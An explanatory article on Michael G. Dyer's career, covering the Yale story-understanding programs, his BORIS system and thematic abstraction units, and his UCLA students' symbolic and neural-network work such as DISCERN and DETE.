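# Michael G. Dyer: From Story-Understanding Programs at Yale to Artificial Intelligence at UCLA

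## Dyer's career and the Yale school of AI

Michael G. Dyer is an American computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He works on natural language understanding, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to get computers to work out what a text means. He wrote *In-Depth Understanding* (1983), a book about BORIS, a program from his doctoral years at Yale that read short stories and answered questions about them. At UCLA he and his students went on to study neural networks and simulated animals, and he argued in print that a computer with the right organization would have a mind.

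Dyer's career is of interest partly because he spent so much of it on one problem. He began with programs whose builders wrote in by hand the knowledge they needed about divorces, lawyers or restaurants. Later his students trained networks to learn some of the same kind of knowledge from examples. AI as a whole made a similar change, and Dyer's work applied both methods to much the same sort of story. UCLA's *M G Dyer*, a short biography, lists more than 100 publications and describes his interests as the meaning of natural language, approached through "symbolic, connectionist, and evolutionary techniques".

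Dyer, in *Prof. Michael G. Dyer HomePage*, gives his posts as follows:

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | University fellow | Yale |
| 1979–81 | Research and teaching assistant | Yale |
| 1982 | Acting instructor | Yale |
| 1982 | Senior research scientist | Cognitive Systems, Inc., New Haven |
| 1983–86 | Assistant professor | UCLA |
| 1984– | Director, Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | UCLA |
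| 1986–92 | Associate professor | UCLA |
| 1992–2016 | Professor | UCLA |
| 2017– | Professor emeritus | UCLA |

He also took his doctorate in 1982, which makes that year a crowded one.

### Schank's group at Yale

The Yale group formed around Roger Schank (1946–2023), who had trained as a linguist and came to Yale from Stanford in 1974. Schank and his students wanted programs that understood ordinary prose roughly as people do. A program read a short text and answered questions about it, including some whose answers were not in the text. The social psychologist Robert Abelson collaborated closely with Schank's group. The group treated its programs as theories of human memory as well as software.

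A program needs more than grammar to understand a story. In his thesis *In-Depth Understanding*, the basis for the later book, Dyer (1982) used two sentences with the same structure to show how much a reader's memory has to supply. Readers are not surprised when a man who has just caught his wife in adultery decides that he needs a lawyer, but they are baffled if he decides that he needs a basketball player. They react differently because of what they already know about adultery, divorce and lawyers. Dyer argued that a theory of understanding has to explain both what such knowledge looks like and how a reader recalls only the relevant part of it.

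Schank arrived with part of an answer: conceptual dependency, a notation for meaning that he had introduced in 1969. It reduces verbs to a small fixed set of primitive acts and records who does what to what, so "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary got a book from John" should have the same representation. The primitive INGEST covers taking any substance into one's body, whether by eating or smoking.

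Dyer contrasted this with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1972 program, which held conversations about a simulated table of toy blocks. SHRDLU turned each phrase into a procedure. For "the red pyramid on a blue block", it looked for a blue block, checked whether a red pyramid sat on top, and if not, moved on to the next. This worked well for blocks but gave no obvious way to represent what a sentence means when there is no table to search. Schank intended his primitives to apply to any subject.

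MARGIE, a program that Schank's group described in 1975, used the notation in three stages. The first turned English into conceptual dependency structures, the second drew inferences from them, and the third turned the results back into English. In the sentence "John ate a hot dog," for example, the word "ate" brings up the INGEST structure, which carries an expectation that something edible will follow. "Hot dog" might mean a sausage or an overheated animal, and the program uses the expectation to select the sausage. It then attaches that meaning to the INGEST structure and stores the result in memory.

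The problem was the second stage, in which MARGIE drew every inference it could, recorded each one in the same notation, and then drew further inferences from those. If each statement led to ten more, the third round alone would add a thousand. Dyer explained that the program had great difficulty with anything longer than a single sentence because it could not limit itself to inferences relevant to the text.

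In 1977 Schank and Abelson offered a partial remedy, the script, which is a stored outline of a routine event such as a restaurant meal. It is used to fill in what a text leaves unsaid. The steps of a script are already in causal order. In the restaurant script, the customer sits down, orders, eats, tips, pays and leaves. The program SAM (1978) used scripts to read very short stories. Dyer gave the example of a story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster from the waitress, leaves a big tip and goes home.

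SAM answered "lobster" when asked what John ate, and "the waitress" when asked who brought it. The story says that John ordered and tipped, but it doesn't mention anyone eating or bringing food to a table. SAM matched John to the role of customer, the lobster to the role of meal and the waitress to the role of server, and the script supplied the missing steps with those names filled in. SAM therefore didn't need to generate hundreds of inferences and sort through them. Its answers were only defaults, based on what usually happens in restaurants, and could be wrong if a diner didn't eat what he ordered.

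Dyer criticized scripts because they contain no purposes. SAM's script had the waitress bringing the food, but nothing in it represented why, and the program could not follow a story in which someone's state of mind led them to depart from the routine. Robert Wilensky, another of Schank's students, addressed this problem in PAM (1978), a program that worked with goals and plans. A goal is something a character wants, and a plan is a known way of getting it. In one of PAM's stories, a hungry woman called Willa picks up the Michelin Guide and gets into her car.

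No sensible library of scripts would include one for being hungry, consulting a restaurant guide and driving off. PAM connected the three events from more general knowledge:

- Eating satisfies hunger.
- Going to a restaurant is one plan for eating.
- A Michelin Guide gives the locations of restaurants.
- Driving is one plan for getting to a place.

PAM treated an action as explained once it found a plan that included the action and served one of the character's goals. Willa's reading and driving are both part of a plan for getting to a restaurant, which is part of a plan for eating. PAM still used scripts, mostly treating them as plans like any others. Its search was smaller than MARGIE's because it looked only for inferences that linked goals with plans.

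By about 1980 the group was also pursuing breadth. Two programs, FRUMP and IPP, skimmed and summarized news stories from the United Press International wire. FRUMP had more than 50 simplified scripts for events such as earthquakes, kidnappings and labor strikes. Both programs skipped words and often missed events in the stories. Dyer chose depth with BORIS, which handled only a few stories, but complicated ones. Understanding them required scripts, goals and plans, together with knowledge of emotions, friendships and legal disputes.

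### The thesis, its supervisor and its funders

Wendy Lehnert supervised Dyer's thesis, though people associate this school with Schank. In the acknowledgments, Dyer called her the overseer of the BORIS project, wrote that the thesis would have been impossible without her, and credited her with helping him turn a chaos of separate problems into a coherent whole. Schank and Abelson were the other readers on the committee. Dyer described Schank as the architect of the laboratory's working environment and credited him and his earlier students with many of the theoretical constructs on which BORIS was based.

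Lehnert had come to AI from mathematics. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, she recalls two years of graduate study in the subject at Yeshiva University in New York before she began at Yale in 1974. According to the University of Massachusetts' *Dr. Wendy G. Lehnert* page, she received her doctorate in 1977 for a computational model of how people answer questions, and then held a joint post at Yale in computer science and psychology. She left for Massachusetts in 1982, the year Dyer finished. Her specialty fits the design of BORIS, which could show that it had understood a story only by answering questions about it.

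BORIS was a group effort. Dyer named Tom Wolf as central to the most recent version and Pete Johnson to earlier ones, and thanked several others for work on the parsers and the component that produced English. Psychologists also contributed. Dyer based the program's processing on records of people choosing titles for stories, summarizing them and answering questions, and researchers at Yale ran experiments on some of the memory structures he proposed.

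The federal government funded Dyer's thesis work, which used stories about divorce, lawsuits and favors between friends. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency supported part of it under a contract that the Office of Naval Research monitored, and the National Science Foundation supported another part. Because of the military funding, the thesis's official distribution list includes several Navy laboratories and Captain Grace Hopper, the computing pioneer. It also includes academics such as Marvin Minsky at MIT and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon.

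### Cognitive Systems, Inc.

In 1982, Dyer worked outside the university at Schank's company, Cognitive Systems. He lists his title there as senior research scientist but does not describe the work. A market report on AI vendors (INPUT, 1985) described Cognitive Systems as a private company that Schank had founded in New Haven in 1979 to build expert systems (programs that apply specialized knowledge to a user's problem) that could accept ordinary English.

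The company was small. INPUT counted 23 employees, 14 of them in research and development, and estimated revenue for fiscal 1984 at $1 million. About nine tenths of that came from professional services and the rest from licenses for T, a version of the programming language Lisp developed at Yale. The products included an English-language interface to a large database of oil wells and an adviser on stock purchases for a Belgian bank. A system for the Coast Guard, then nearly complete, read telexes in which ships reported their positions and routes. By comparison, Artificial Intelligence Corporation, the leading seller of programs for querying databases in English, had more than 260 installations of its main product and revenue that INPUT estimated at $4 million.

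A quarrel from the summer of 1983 gives some idea of what these programs could do. A letter to *Psychology Today* had complained that a program Cognitive Systems built for an oil company was friendly only if users followed its rules and typed the expected input. Shwartz (1983), in *Reply from Cognitive Systems*, answered that the program's job was to handle queries about oil wells, and that nobody had designed or advertised it as a general natural language system. His reply is fair, but it also concedes that the program was limited to a narrow subject. Such a program draws on the knowledge its builders have given it, so they have to do more building for each new subject.

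### The laboratory at UCLA

Dyer moved to Los Angeles in 1983 and has directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 1984, according to his own list of posts. He does not list himself as its founder. Dyer (1985), in *Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of California, Los Angeles*, described the laboratory as one of three loosely connected AI groups in the computer science department. Its main concerns were natural language processing and the modeling of human thought, which continued the work of the Yale program. The Cognitive Systems Laboratory, which shared only its name with Schank's company, studied search, logic programming and formal methods. The Robotics and Vision Laboratory worked on robot control in manufacturing, pattern recognition and expert systems for real-time processing.

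UCLA's pages are inconsistent about Dyer's present position. His faculty profile, *Michael Dyer*, describes him as "currently Director" of the laboratory and does not mention retirement. The *Emeriti Faculty* page lists him among the retired professors but reprints the same biography, including the word "currently". That biography is probably old, since it credits him with over 90 publications, while his other UCLA biography credits him with over 100. Dyer's own list is the better guide. It gives emeritus status from 2017 and no end date for the directorship, and a retired professor can keep a laboratory title.

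### Symbolic AI and connectionism

At UCLA Dyer worked in two traditions that many researchers regarded as rivals. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit structures and rules, usually written by hand. In the restaurant script, for example, someone wrote down that ordering comes before eating, and anyone can read that in the file. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple units, which usually learn from examples. Each unit holds a number and passes a signal to its neighbors along connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs are close to correct. A trained network may answer correctly that John ate the lobster even though no line in it states that diners eat what they order. A symbolic programmer has to supply all the knowledge but can inspect and correct each piece. Connectionists can leave much of that work to training,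 but it is then harder to find out what the network has learned.

*Prof. Michael G. Dyer HomePage* lists Dyer's past projects under two headings, "Symbolic" and "Neural/Connectionist". The symbolic projects include OpEd, which read short editorials about economics and answered questions about their authors' beliefs. The neural projects include DISCERN, which learned to read stories based on scripts and learned the meanings of the words in the process. The division is not strict, because one project listed as symbolic produced a network that generated English and Japanese sentences. It was a "localist" network, in which a single unit stands for a whole concept, so a person can point to the unit for "eat" or "restaurant". That may be why Dyer listed it with the symbolic work.

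## BORIS and the case for hand-built knowledge

BORIS is Dyer's fullest argument for the symbolic approach. In his thesis, he argued that a reader brings many kinds of stored knowledge to a story at once and applies them to each word as it arrives. Each of the earlier Yale programs handled only one or two kinds. The group first tried to read complicated stories by running three of them in turn: the parser from MARGIE (the component that turned English into meaning structures), SAM with its scripts, and PAM with its goals and plans. Dyer reported that this failed because each program worked in isolation. The parser had to choose a word's meaning without using what SAM or PAM had already inferred about the story, even when that would have settled the choice.

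BORIS combined seventeen kinds of knowledge in one program, including knowledge of places, physical objects and social roles. Dyer, Wolf and Korsin presented it in a paper, *BORIS*, at the 1981 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

BORIS read text from left to right and never went back over it. Each word in its dictionary came with a piece of meaning and a set of small procedures that Dyer called demons. A demon waits until some condition holds, does one job and deletes itself. The word "write", for example, started two demons, one for writing a letter and one for writing for publication. When the next words were "to Ann", the letter demon ran and the other disappeared. BORIS then fetched its stored knowledge about letters, which started more demons to look for a writer, a reader and a message.

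This could have led to the same flood of inferences that overwhelmed MARGIE. Seventeen kinds of knowledge form 136 possible pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. BORIS checked only 28 of the pairs. When it read an emotion word, for instance, it looked only for a connection with a goal, a planning failure, or one character's expression of sympathy or envy toward another.

### Reading the divorce story

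The story Dyer used most has five paragraphs. Richard, a lawyer, has lost touch with Paul, a college roommate who once lent him money. Paul writes that his wife, Sarah, wants a divorce, along with the house, the car, the children and alimony. They arrange to have lunch. On the way, Richard nearly runs over an old man, which upsets him so much that he has three drinks at the restaurant and then spills coffee on Paul. He drives Paul home for a change of clothes, and Paul finds Sarah in the bedroom with another man. Richard sees them too, and because he can be a witness, Sarah's case collapses.

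The first difficulty is the debt, because the phrase "which was never paid back" leaves out who failed to pay whom. BORIS filled in the names from its stored outline of borrowing and marked the last step, repayment, as missing. In the next clause, Richard has no idea where to find Paul. BORIS had a rule to check whether bad news that follows a missing event prevented that event. A borrower has to find a lender to repay him, so BORIS connected the two facts. When someone asked why Richard hadn't paid Paul back, BORIS used that link to answer, "RICHARD DID NOT KNOW WHERE PAUL WAS."

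Paul writes that he is hoping for a favor from the only lawyer he knows. Readers are never told that Richard is that lawyer or that he takes the case. By the end of the sentence in which Richard "eagerly" picks up the phone, most of the people Dyer and his colleagues asked about the story had nevertheless concluded that he would take it. BORIS reached the same conclusion with two rules. It used one to interpret "eagerly" as a positive feeling about the act, and the other to infer that a person who feels positive about a request for help has adopted the goal of helping. If Richard had picked up the phone "morosely", a matching pair of rules would have pointed to a refusal.

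The lunch is at once a restaurant meal, the revival of a friendship and a meeting between a lawyer and a client. An early version of BORIS stopped as soon as it had one explanation for an event and missed the others. Another version tried every piece of knowledge on every event, and much of that processing was wasted. In the design Dyer settled on, BORIS checked each event at four levels (routine, goals and plans, theme, and social role) and then moved on to the next.

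Much of BORIS's reading of the bedroom scene depended on the word "another". BORIS searched its memory for Sarah's relationships, found her husband, and took "another man" to mean a man other than Paul. In a second divorce story, a man has lunch with "another teacher", and BORIS inferred from the same word that the man was a teacher too. In the bedroom scene, BORIS went on to reason that the bedroom suggested sex, that sex outside a marriage broke the marriage contract, and that a judge with an eyewitness to the breach would side with Paul. When asked why Sarah lost her case, it could then answer "SARAH COMMITTED ADULTERY."

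### Emotions as evidence about goals

Earlier story programs largely ignored characters' feelings. Dyer included them because an emotion word carries information about whether a goal has succeeded or failed, even when the text never mentions the goal. BORIS recorded each feeling as positive or negative, together with the character who had it and the situation that caused it. Optional entries covered the other person involved, the strength of the feeling and whether the character was looking ahead to an outcome or had failed to expect it. Some of the definitions were:

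| Word | Feeling | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | Positive | The character achieved a goal |
| Grateful | Positive | Someone else achieved it for the character |
| Worried | Negative | The character expects to lose something |
| Relieved | Positive | An earlier worry did not come true |
| Guilty | Negative | The character made someone else's goal fail |

BORIS used these definitions to work out whom pronouns referred to. The sentence "He sounded extremely relieved and grateful" comes after the phone call, and "he" could be either man. Only Paul was in trouble and only Paul had asked for help, so "relieved" and "grateful" both fit him.

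The near accident shows why BORIS represented Richard's feelings separately from his situation. Richard hit nobody, so he had nothing to put right by the time he reached the restaurant, but he was still upset. BORIS treated his distress as the cause of a new goal, getting rid of the bad feeling, and drinking as the plan for achieving it. When someone asked "Why did Richard get drunk?", it replied "RICHARD WAS UPSET ABOUT ALMOST RUNNING OVER THE OLD MAN."

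Emotions also revealed relationships, because people feel bad about their friends' failures and good about their enemies'. Paul's bad news is "unfortunate" in the story because Richard is his friend. If the sentence had begun with "fortunately", a reader would infer that Richard disliked Paul.

Dyer argued that a program could work out what characters' emotions signify without having any of its own, and he did not suggest that BORIS felt anything. The method could not handle frustration, which depends on a run of failed plans, or awe and reverence, which depend on attitudes and beliefs. Some answers were also coarse. In the thesis's sample session, BORIS described Richard as "unhappy" when the coffee spilled, while the chapter on emotion gives "embarrassed" as the answer to the same question.

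### Thematic abstraction units

A program could answer all these questions and still miss the point of the story. Dyer noticed that readers often express the point as an adage. One of his examples was a news item about a minister who criticized President Carter for giving an interview to *Playboy*. The minister did so in an interview with *Penthouse*. Readers often responded with "the pot calling the kettle black". Dyer proposed that people store such patterns as thematic abstraction units (TAUs), which describe a planning failure without its particular subject matter. A TAU has four parts:

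- the plan that someone used
- the effect that the person intended
- the reason the plan failed
- a way to avoid such a failure, or recover from it, next time

One TAU corresponds to the adage about closing the barn door after the horse has escaped. Someone has a plan that would protect something they want to keep, but doesn't use it until after they have lost it. The plan then fails because it could have prevented the loss but can't undo it. The advice for next time is to use the plan before the loss happens.

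Dyer's group gave one person this adage, along with the word "education", and asked for an episode from his life. He recalled a university where he could never get the research facilities he wanted. His chairman offered to acquire them only after he had applied to a second university and been accepted, and by then he had decided to leave. Like the farmer, the chairman acted too late to prevent a loss that he might have prevented earlier. The memory contains no farm, so shared subject matter cannot explain why the adage brought it back. Dyer proposed that the man had stored the episode under the TAU.

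Stories that share a TAU are more likely to bring each other to mind if they also share a subject. Dyer gave the example of a farmer who refuses his hired hand a raise until the man gets an offer from a neighbor. That story and the university episode both concern employment, so each is more likely to remind someone of the other than of the escaped horse.

A reader starts looking for a TAU when a goal fails, when an expectation fails or when a character picks a strange plan. The reader then judges the plan on eleven measures, including cost, risk, legitimacy and the planner's skill. Suppose a man with one pimple on his chin decides to have a face-lift. His strange choice of plan is enough to start the search, even though nothing has failed. The operation might well work, but so would cheaper plans, and this mismatch in cost leads to the TAU for excessive measures, whose adage is "killing a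 fly with an elephant gun".

BORIS itself used TAUs mainly to interpret sentences and find answers. When Paul discovered Sarah, the program activated the TAU for catching someone red-handed, in which one party secretly breaks an agreement and the other sees it happen. This TAU included an expectation of surprise, so BORIS interpreted "he nearly had a heart attack" as shock rather than a medical emergency. TAUs also helped it choose what was worth reporting. When someone asked what happened at the restaurant, BORIS searched its TAUs first and answered that Richard spilled coffee on Paul, not that the two men discussed the case, which was also true but less interesting.

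BORIS did less than Dyer's theory described. It could not name an adage for a story because the component that produced English did not turn TAUs into adages, and it could not recall one story while reading another because its memory held only one story at a time. Dyer listed both as future work. The thesis discusses more than twenty TAUs, but its list of the major structures for the divorce stories contains six, and the barn-door TAU is not one of them. Dyer returned to the subject in *Understanding Stories Through Morals and Remindings* (1983).

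An experiment with people provides better evidence. Colleen Seifert, a psychology researcher at Yale, had eight people read three stories, each with a different TAU, and write a new story with a similar structure for each one. Twenty other people then sorted the 24 new stories into groups with "similar plots". The stories fell into three clear clusters, one for each TAU. For every pair of stories within a cluster, at least nine of the twenty people had put the two together. Subject matter had less influence, although some stories with different TAUs shared a setting, such as a school or a search for a job.

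The experiment supports the claim that people can recognize these patterns across different subjects. It is weaker evidence that readers look for them unprompted or organize their memories around them, because participants were told to sort by plot, which discouraged them from sorting by subject.

### One parser for reading and answering

Early versions of BORIS had one parser for stories and another for questions. The story parser passed each sentence to a separate component, which worked out how the event fitted into the rest of the story. The question parser had no such component, so it searched the program's memory of the story as it read each question. This worked well enough that the group dropped the separate component and used the question parser's method for both jobs. Dyer also thought it very unlikely that people use one mechanism to understand stories and a fundamentally different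 one to answer questions.

The phrase "pay back" illustrates the advantage. The question of why Richard hadn't paid Paul back is about a debt if Richard owes Paul money, but about revenge if Paul has killed Richard's wife and escaped to Argentina. Grammar and a dictionary are not enough to distinguish the two meanings, so the parser has to consult the story while it is still reading the question.

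As a result, BORIS often had the answer before the question ended. In the second divorce story, George finds his wife Ann in bed with another man. When asked "How did Ann feel when George caught her cheating on him?", BORIS had found the answer, surprise, by the time it reached "caught her". It needed the last three words only to check that the question matched the story. When a question contained a false assumption, such as that Sarah had written to Richard, the program could point out the mistake.

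The other consequence, which surprised the group, was that the parser added events to memory when it read questions, as it did when it read stories. The fourth paragraph of the first divorce story ends with Richard's offer to drive Paul home. At that point someone asked BORIS why Paul went home, and then why he changed his clothes. BORIS answered both questions, and afterwards its memory contained Paul's arrival and his change of clothes as events that had happened, although the story had mentioned only the offer.

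Dyer and his colleagues first thought this was a bug. They then noticed that it resembled a finding by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments had shown that questions can alter what eyewitnesses remember. Preliminary experiments at Yale found a similar effect in people who had read stories. The effect was more likely when the new detail did not conflict with anything important in the plot.

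Dyer's explanation was that memory is partly reconstruction. BORIS was designed to avoid storing anything it could work out again from general knowledge. If a customer had coffee in a restaurant, the program did not record that someone served it, but it did record a waitress spilling it. Because so much has to be reconstructed, neither a program nor a person can easily tell whether an ordinary detail came from the story or from a question. Dyer had put the main ideas into the title of a 1981 conference paper, *Integration, Unification, Reconstruction, Modification*. The effect supports his design because nobody built it in deliberately, though a different design might produce the same error.

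### The cost of writing it all down

The thesis prints three stories that BORIS read, two about divorces and one about a supposed kidnapping. BORIS's dictionary had about 300 words and 20 phrases, and the group had made little effort to extend it beyond what the divorce stories and the program's answers required. The program had more than 100 demons, and the second divorce story set off over 1,000 copies of them. BORIS took about 20 minutes to read that story and answer around 30 questions.

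Like the oil-well program at Cognitive Systems, BORIS needed more hand-built knowledge for each new subject. A story about a shipwreck would have needed new structures for ships, storms and rescues, as well as new words and probably new demons. The limit of 28 connections kept the search manageable but did not reduce the number of facts people had to supply. Language models have since avoided this work by learning about divorces, lawyers and restaurants from large amounts of text.

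Hand-written rules could also lead to odd reasons for correct answers. In the kidnapping story, a stranger claims to have taken John's daughter Susan, who then walks in after a gymnastics meet. When someone asked whether John had kidnapped Susan, BORIS replied "NO. HE WAS HER FATHER." Fathers sometimes abduct their children, so a better reason would have been that nobody had kidnapped her.

Dyer expected critics to call a program ad hoc if it read only one story, and he offered the second divorce story in reply. It has many of the same elements as the first, in a different order. George discovers the adultery near the beginning, the case goes to court, and he loses because he has no witness. Dyer first writes that BORIS needed no additional knowledge to read the story, but two pages later he says he had to add some knowledge and rules. The second statement is more specific and probably the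 accurate one. He also reports that the structures common to both stories needed no changes, which is some evidence that they were general, though limited because the two stories have so much in common.

He did not claim that BORIS could handle ordinary news. It might be quite some time, he wrote, before the United Press International wire carried a story with the right combination of knowledge. More broadly, he defended programs like BORIS as experiments. No program had solved natural language, so each was in that sense a failure, and its value lay in what its builders learned from it. For example, the group first devised TAUs because it had trouble representing the second paragraph of the first divorce story. His argument is a good defense of BORIS as psychology, but it in effect concedes the engineering objection, since it offers no method for getting from 300 words to 30,000.

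Dyer recognized that a fuller theory would need learning. The number of TAUs in a person's memory is open-ended, he argued, and people acquire new ones from their own failures. He considered an actor who dates a woman for years without marrying her and loses more than $100,000 when she sues for support. "Don't get involved with women" would be too general a lesson, and avoiding women with dark hair like hers would be too specific. A more useful lesson is that informal arrangements can create legal obligations. It would also apply to a landowner who kindly lets people live on his land and then loses it to them in court. BORIS could not find lessons at that level of generality on its own, and Dyer left the problem to future research.

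## Students at UCLA and the move to neural networks and simulated animals

Dyer's thesis left open how a program could acquire knowledge on its own, and many of his students at UCLA worked on that problem. Dyer's *Doctoral Dissertations* lists 19 computer science doctorates that he chaired between 1987 and 2014, and two that he co-chaired in other departments. Five of the computer science dissertations became books.

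| Year | Student | Subject | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Uri Zernik | Learning phrases from context | RINA |
| 1987 | Erik Mueller | Daydreaming | DAYDREAMER |
| 1988 | Michael Pazzani | Learning causes and effects | OCCAM |
| 1988 | Michael Gasser (applied linguistics) | Producing sentences in two languages | CHIE |
| 1989 | Sergio Alvarado | Arguments in editorials | OpEd |
| 1989 | Charles Dolan | Stories with a moral | CRAM |
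| 1989 | Richard Feifer (education) | Tutoring students in mapping a text | SHERLOCK |
| 1990 | Risto Miikkulainen | Stories based on scripts | DISCERN |
| 1991 | Geunbae Lee | Goals and plans in stories | DYNASTY |
| 1991 | Valeriy Nenov | Learning words from sight and movement | DETE |
| 1991 | Alexander Quilici | Argumentative dialogues | CM |
| 1991 | John Reeves | Moral judgment in stories | THUNDER |
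| 1992 | Scott Turner | Storytelling | MINSTREL |
| 1993 | Jack Hodges | Simple mechanical devices | EDISON |
| 1997 | Ronald Sumida | Networks for language processing | |
| 2000 | Frederick Crabbe | Simulated agents that learn to build | DiscoTech |
| 2002 | Anand Panangadan | Simulated agents that build from a plan | ConAg |
| 2003 | Gerald Chao | Choosing word meanings by probability | |
| 2006 | Michael Williams | Signals and cooperation | |
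| 2010 | Trent Lange | Inference in a structured network | ROBIN |
| 2014 | David Jurgens | Word meanings when data are scarce | |

Dyer continued to supervise symbolic work after some of his students had turned to neural networks. Of the four students who finished in 1991, Lee and Nenov built neural systems, while Quilici and Reeves built symbolic ones. Turner and Hodges completed symbolic dissertations after that.

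### Symbolic programs and the first that learned

Some of the symbolic work filled gaps in BORIS, which could not recall one story while reading another. In *Past Research Projects*, Dyer describes Mueller's DAYDREAMER as a model of a continuous stream of thought. It used emotions and themes to connect memories, so one memory could bring up another without a question to prompt it.

Turner's MINSTREL wrote stories to illustrate a given theme. Earlier Yale programs had reasoned about what characters wanted, but MINSTREL also had an author's goals, which can conflict with those of the characters. For example, a knight wants to win his fight, but an author writing about the danger of haste needs him to rush in and lose.

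Reeves called his dissertation *Computational Morality*. His program, THUNDER, read ironic stories and judged whether the characters had acted ethically. He treated these judgments as conflicts between beliefs, such as when a character considers an act acceptable but a reader considers it wrong.

Alvarado's OpEd applied similar methods to editorials, recording which of an author's beliefs supported or attacked which others. Alvarado developed it with Dyer and Margot Flowers, a frequent collaborator at UCLA who co-wrote five of the 16 conference papers listed in ML Anthology's *Dyer, Michael G*.

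Two of the earliest dissertations dealt with learning, and neither used a neural network. Zernik's RINA added phrases to its dictionary after encountering them in context. Pazzani's OCCAM learned about international economic sanctions by combining similarity-based and explanation-based learning. In the first method, a program compares several cases and keeps what they have in common. In the second, it uses existing knowledge to explain the outcome of a single case and keeps only the features necessary to the explanation.

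The second method suits the example in Dyer's thesis of the actor whose former girlfriend sued him for support. Her dark hair doesn't help explain why she could sue, so a program would leave it out of the lesson. However, the program needs some knowledge of law and relationships before it can explain anything, which someone has to supply or the program has to learn from earlier cases.

### How DISCERN learned to read

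Miikkulainen's DISCERN read the kind of restaurant story that Schank's group had given to SAM, but Miikkulainen did not write the script into it as rules. In *Text and Discourse Understanding*, Miikkulainen (1998) set out to show that neural networks could process language about as well as symbolic programs. He used distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern of values across many units rather than a single symbol.

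DISCERN divided the work among several networks. Fidelman, Miikkulainen and Hoffman (2005), in *A Subsymbolic Model of Complex Story Understanding*, describe the sequence:

1. A sentence parser reads one word at a time and works out who did what to whom.
2. A story parser combines the sentences into a single record of the script and its details, such as the customer and the food.
3. An episodic memory stores that record.
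4. A story generator turns the record back into a series of events.
5. A sentence generator puts each event into words.

Other networks answered questions. Miikkulainen trained the parts separately but at the same time, and they learned to handle one another's output. When he connected them, each could filter out some of the errors in its input.

*Subsymbolic Natural Language Processing* (Bookman, 1994), a review of Miikkulainen's book on DISCERN, discusses a three-sentence example in which John goes to a restaurant called MaMaison, asks the waiter for lobster and leaves a big tip. DISCERN inferred from the lobster and the tip that the restaurant was fancy and the food was good. Because DISCERN had learned from examples which events go together, its paraphrases could also include events that a story left out, as SAM's answers did.

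The most original part was how it learned what words meant. Each word began as a random pattern of numbers. A network took the patterns for a sentence as input and produced an output, which the training procedure compared with the correct one. Backpropagation, the usual method for training such networks, then calculated how much each connection had contributed to the error and adjusted its strength.

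Normally the adjustments stop there, and the patterns for the words stay as they were. Miikkulainen and Dyer extended the calculation to the input, so that training changed the words as well. If *x* is one number in the pattern for "lobster" and *E* is the error, the new value is

*x* − η(∂*E*/∂*x*)

Here ∂*E*/∂*x* measures how the error changes when *x* rises slightly, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If a higher *x* would increase the error, training lowers *x*. The new pattern goes into a shared dictionary, and every other network uses it from then on.

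Words that occur in similar roles receive similar corrections, so their patterns become alike. "Lobster" and "steak" might end up with similar patterns because people in the stories order and eat both. No single number in either pattern has to stand for "edible". The method also makes training harder, because the correct outputs contain words too, and the networks have to learn to produce the new patterns for those words as they change.

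If John and Bob do the same sorts of things in the training stories, the patterns for their names will become almost identical, and the program may mix up which of them ate the lobster. Miikkulainen solved this by giving each name two parts, one for its learned meaning and one to identify the individual. He could then create a new person by copying the learned meaning and changing only the identifying part.

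The dictionary had two maps, and training placed similar items near each other on each. One arranged words by spelling, with "ball" near "doll", and the other by meaning, with "predator" near "prey". A small error on either map could therefore produce a neighboring word. Bookman noted that these slips resembled mistakes that people with dyslexia or aphasia make. The episodic memory was also a map, and when it held several similar stories, it was more likely to retrieve the latest.

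### What DISCERN could not do

Miikkulainen trained DISCERN on three scripts with three versions of each. For example, the restaurant script covered fancy restaurants, coffee shops and fast food. As Fidelman and colleagues explain, this restricted the program to nine story structures. It could handle different people and meals within a structure, but not a story that combined two scripts or departed from all nine structures, such as the divorce story that BORIS read.

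Bookman admired the book and called the system a vast improvement on Schank's scripts, but he doubted the method would scale. Plenty of ordinary restaurants serve lobster, so the inference about MaMaison was weak. DISCERN also tended to average the alternatives it had seen, and he expected this to fail with thousands of different stories. He thought networks of this kind would do poorly with exceptions and new situations.

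DISCERN still needed much human design. Miikkulainen chose the nine structures, and the networks learned from examples labeled with who did what. The division into scripts, a dictionary and an episodic memory came from symbolic research. DISCERN is good evidence that a network can learn the contents of a script, but not that a network can discover that scripts are a useful way to organize a story.

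### Dyer's case for combining the methods

Dyer argued in 1991 that a theory of high-level thought needed features of both symbolic programs and neural networks. Symbolic programs can create new structures, point from one structure to another and use variables. For example, a symbolic program can apply the rule that if X lends money to Y, then Y owes X, to Richard and Paul, or to two people who are new to it, by putting their names in place of X and Y. Dyer thought that the neural networks of the time lacked these abilities. The advantage of the networks was that each distributed representation carried many expectations from experience.

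His students tried several ways to combine neural networks with symbolic processing. Miikkulainen's method for names let a network treat John and Bob as separate individuals who shared a learned meaning. Lange's ROBIN was a more symbolic, localist network, with one unit per concept. It kept track of who or what filled each role by passing along a distinctive level of activity, called a signature.

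Dyer (1994), in *Toward Synthesizing Artificial Neural Networks that Exhibit Cooperative Intelligent Behavior*, gave the example of the word "pot." A pot that someone washes in the dishwasher is a cooking vessel, but pot that someone hides there "to keep from getting busted" is probably marijuana. The network used the person's plan to choose the right meaning, much as PAM had explained why Willa picked up a restaurant guide.

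ROBIN was a hand-designed network, and OCCAM was a symbolic program that learned. The choice between symbols and networks therefore did not determine how much knowledge a programmer had to supply. By then, Dyer was willing to combine symbols with networks and hand-coded knowledge with learning.

### From words to sights and movements

DISCERN learned about lobster only from other words, whereas Nenov's DETE connected words to a simple visual world. In *Learning Language via Perceptual/Motor Experiences*, Dyer and Nenov (1993) proposed that young children learn what words mean by hearing them while looking at and handling things. DETE had a screen of 64 by 64 points that showed up to five colored shapes. It also had an "eye" that could move and zoom, and a "finger" that could push the shapes.

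DETE learned from scenes paired with descriptions, starting with single words. To teach it "circle", for example, the researchers showed it circles of many colors and sizes in different places, so that shape was the only thing the scenes had in common. After training, it could describe a scene or produce one from a description. Given the words "red triangle moves up, hits blue circle and bounces", it built the scene as the words came in. "Moves" started the triangle at a default speed and direction, and "up" then corrected the direction.

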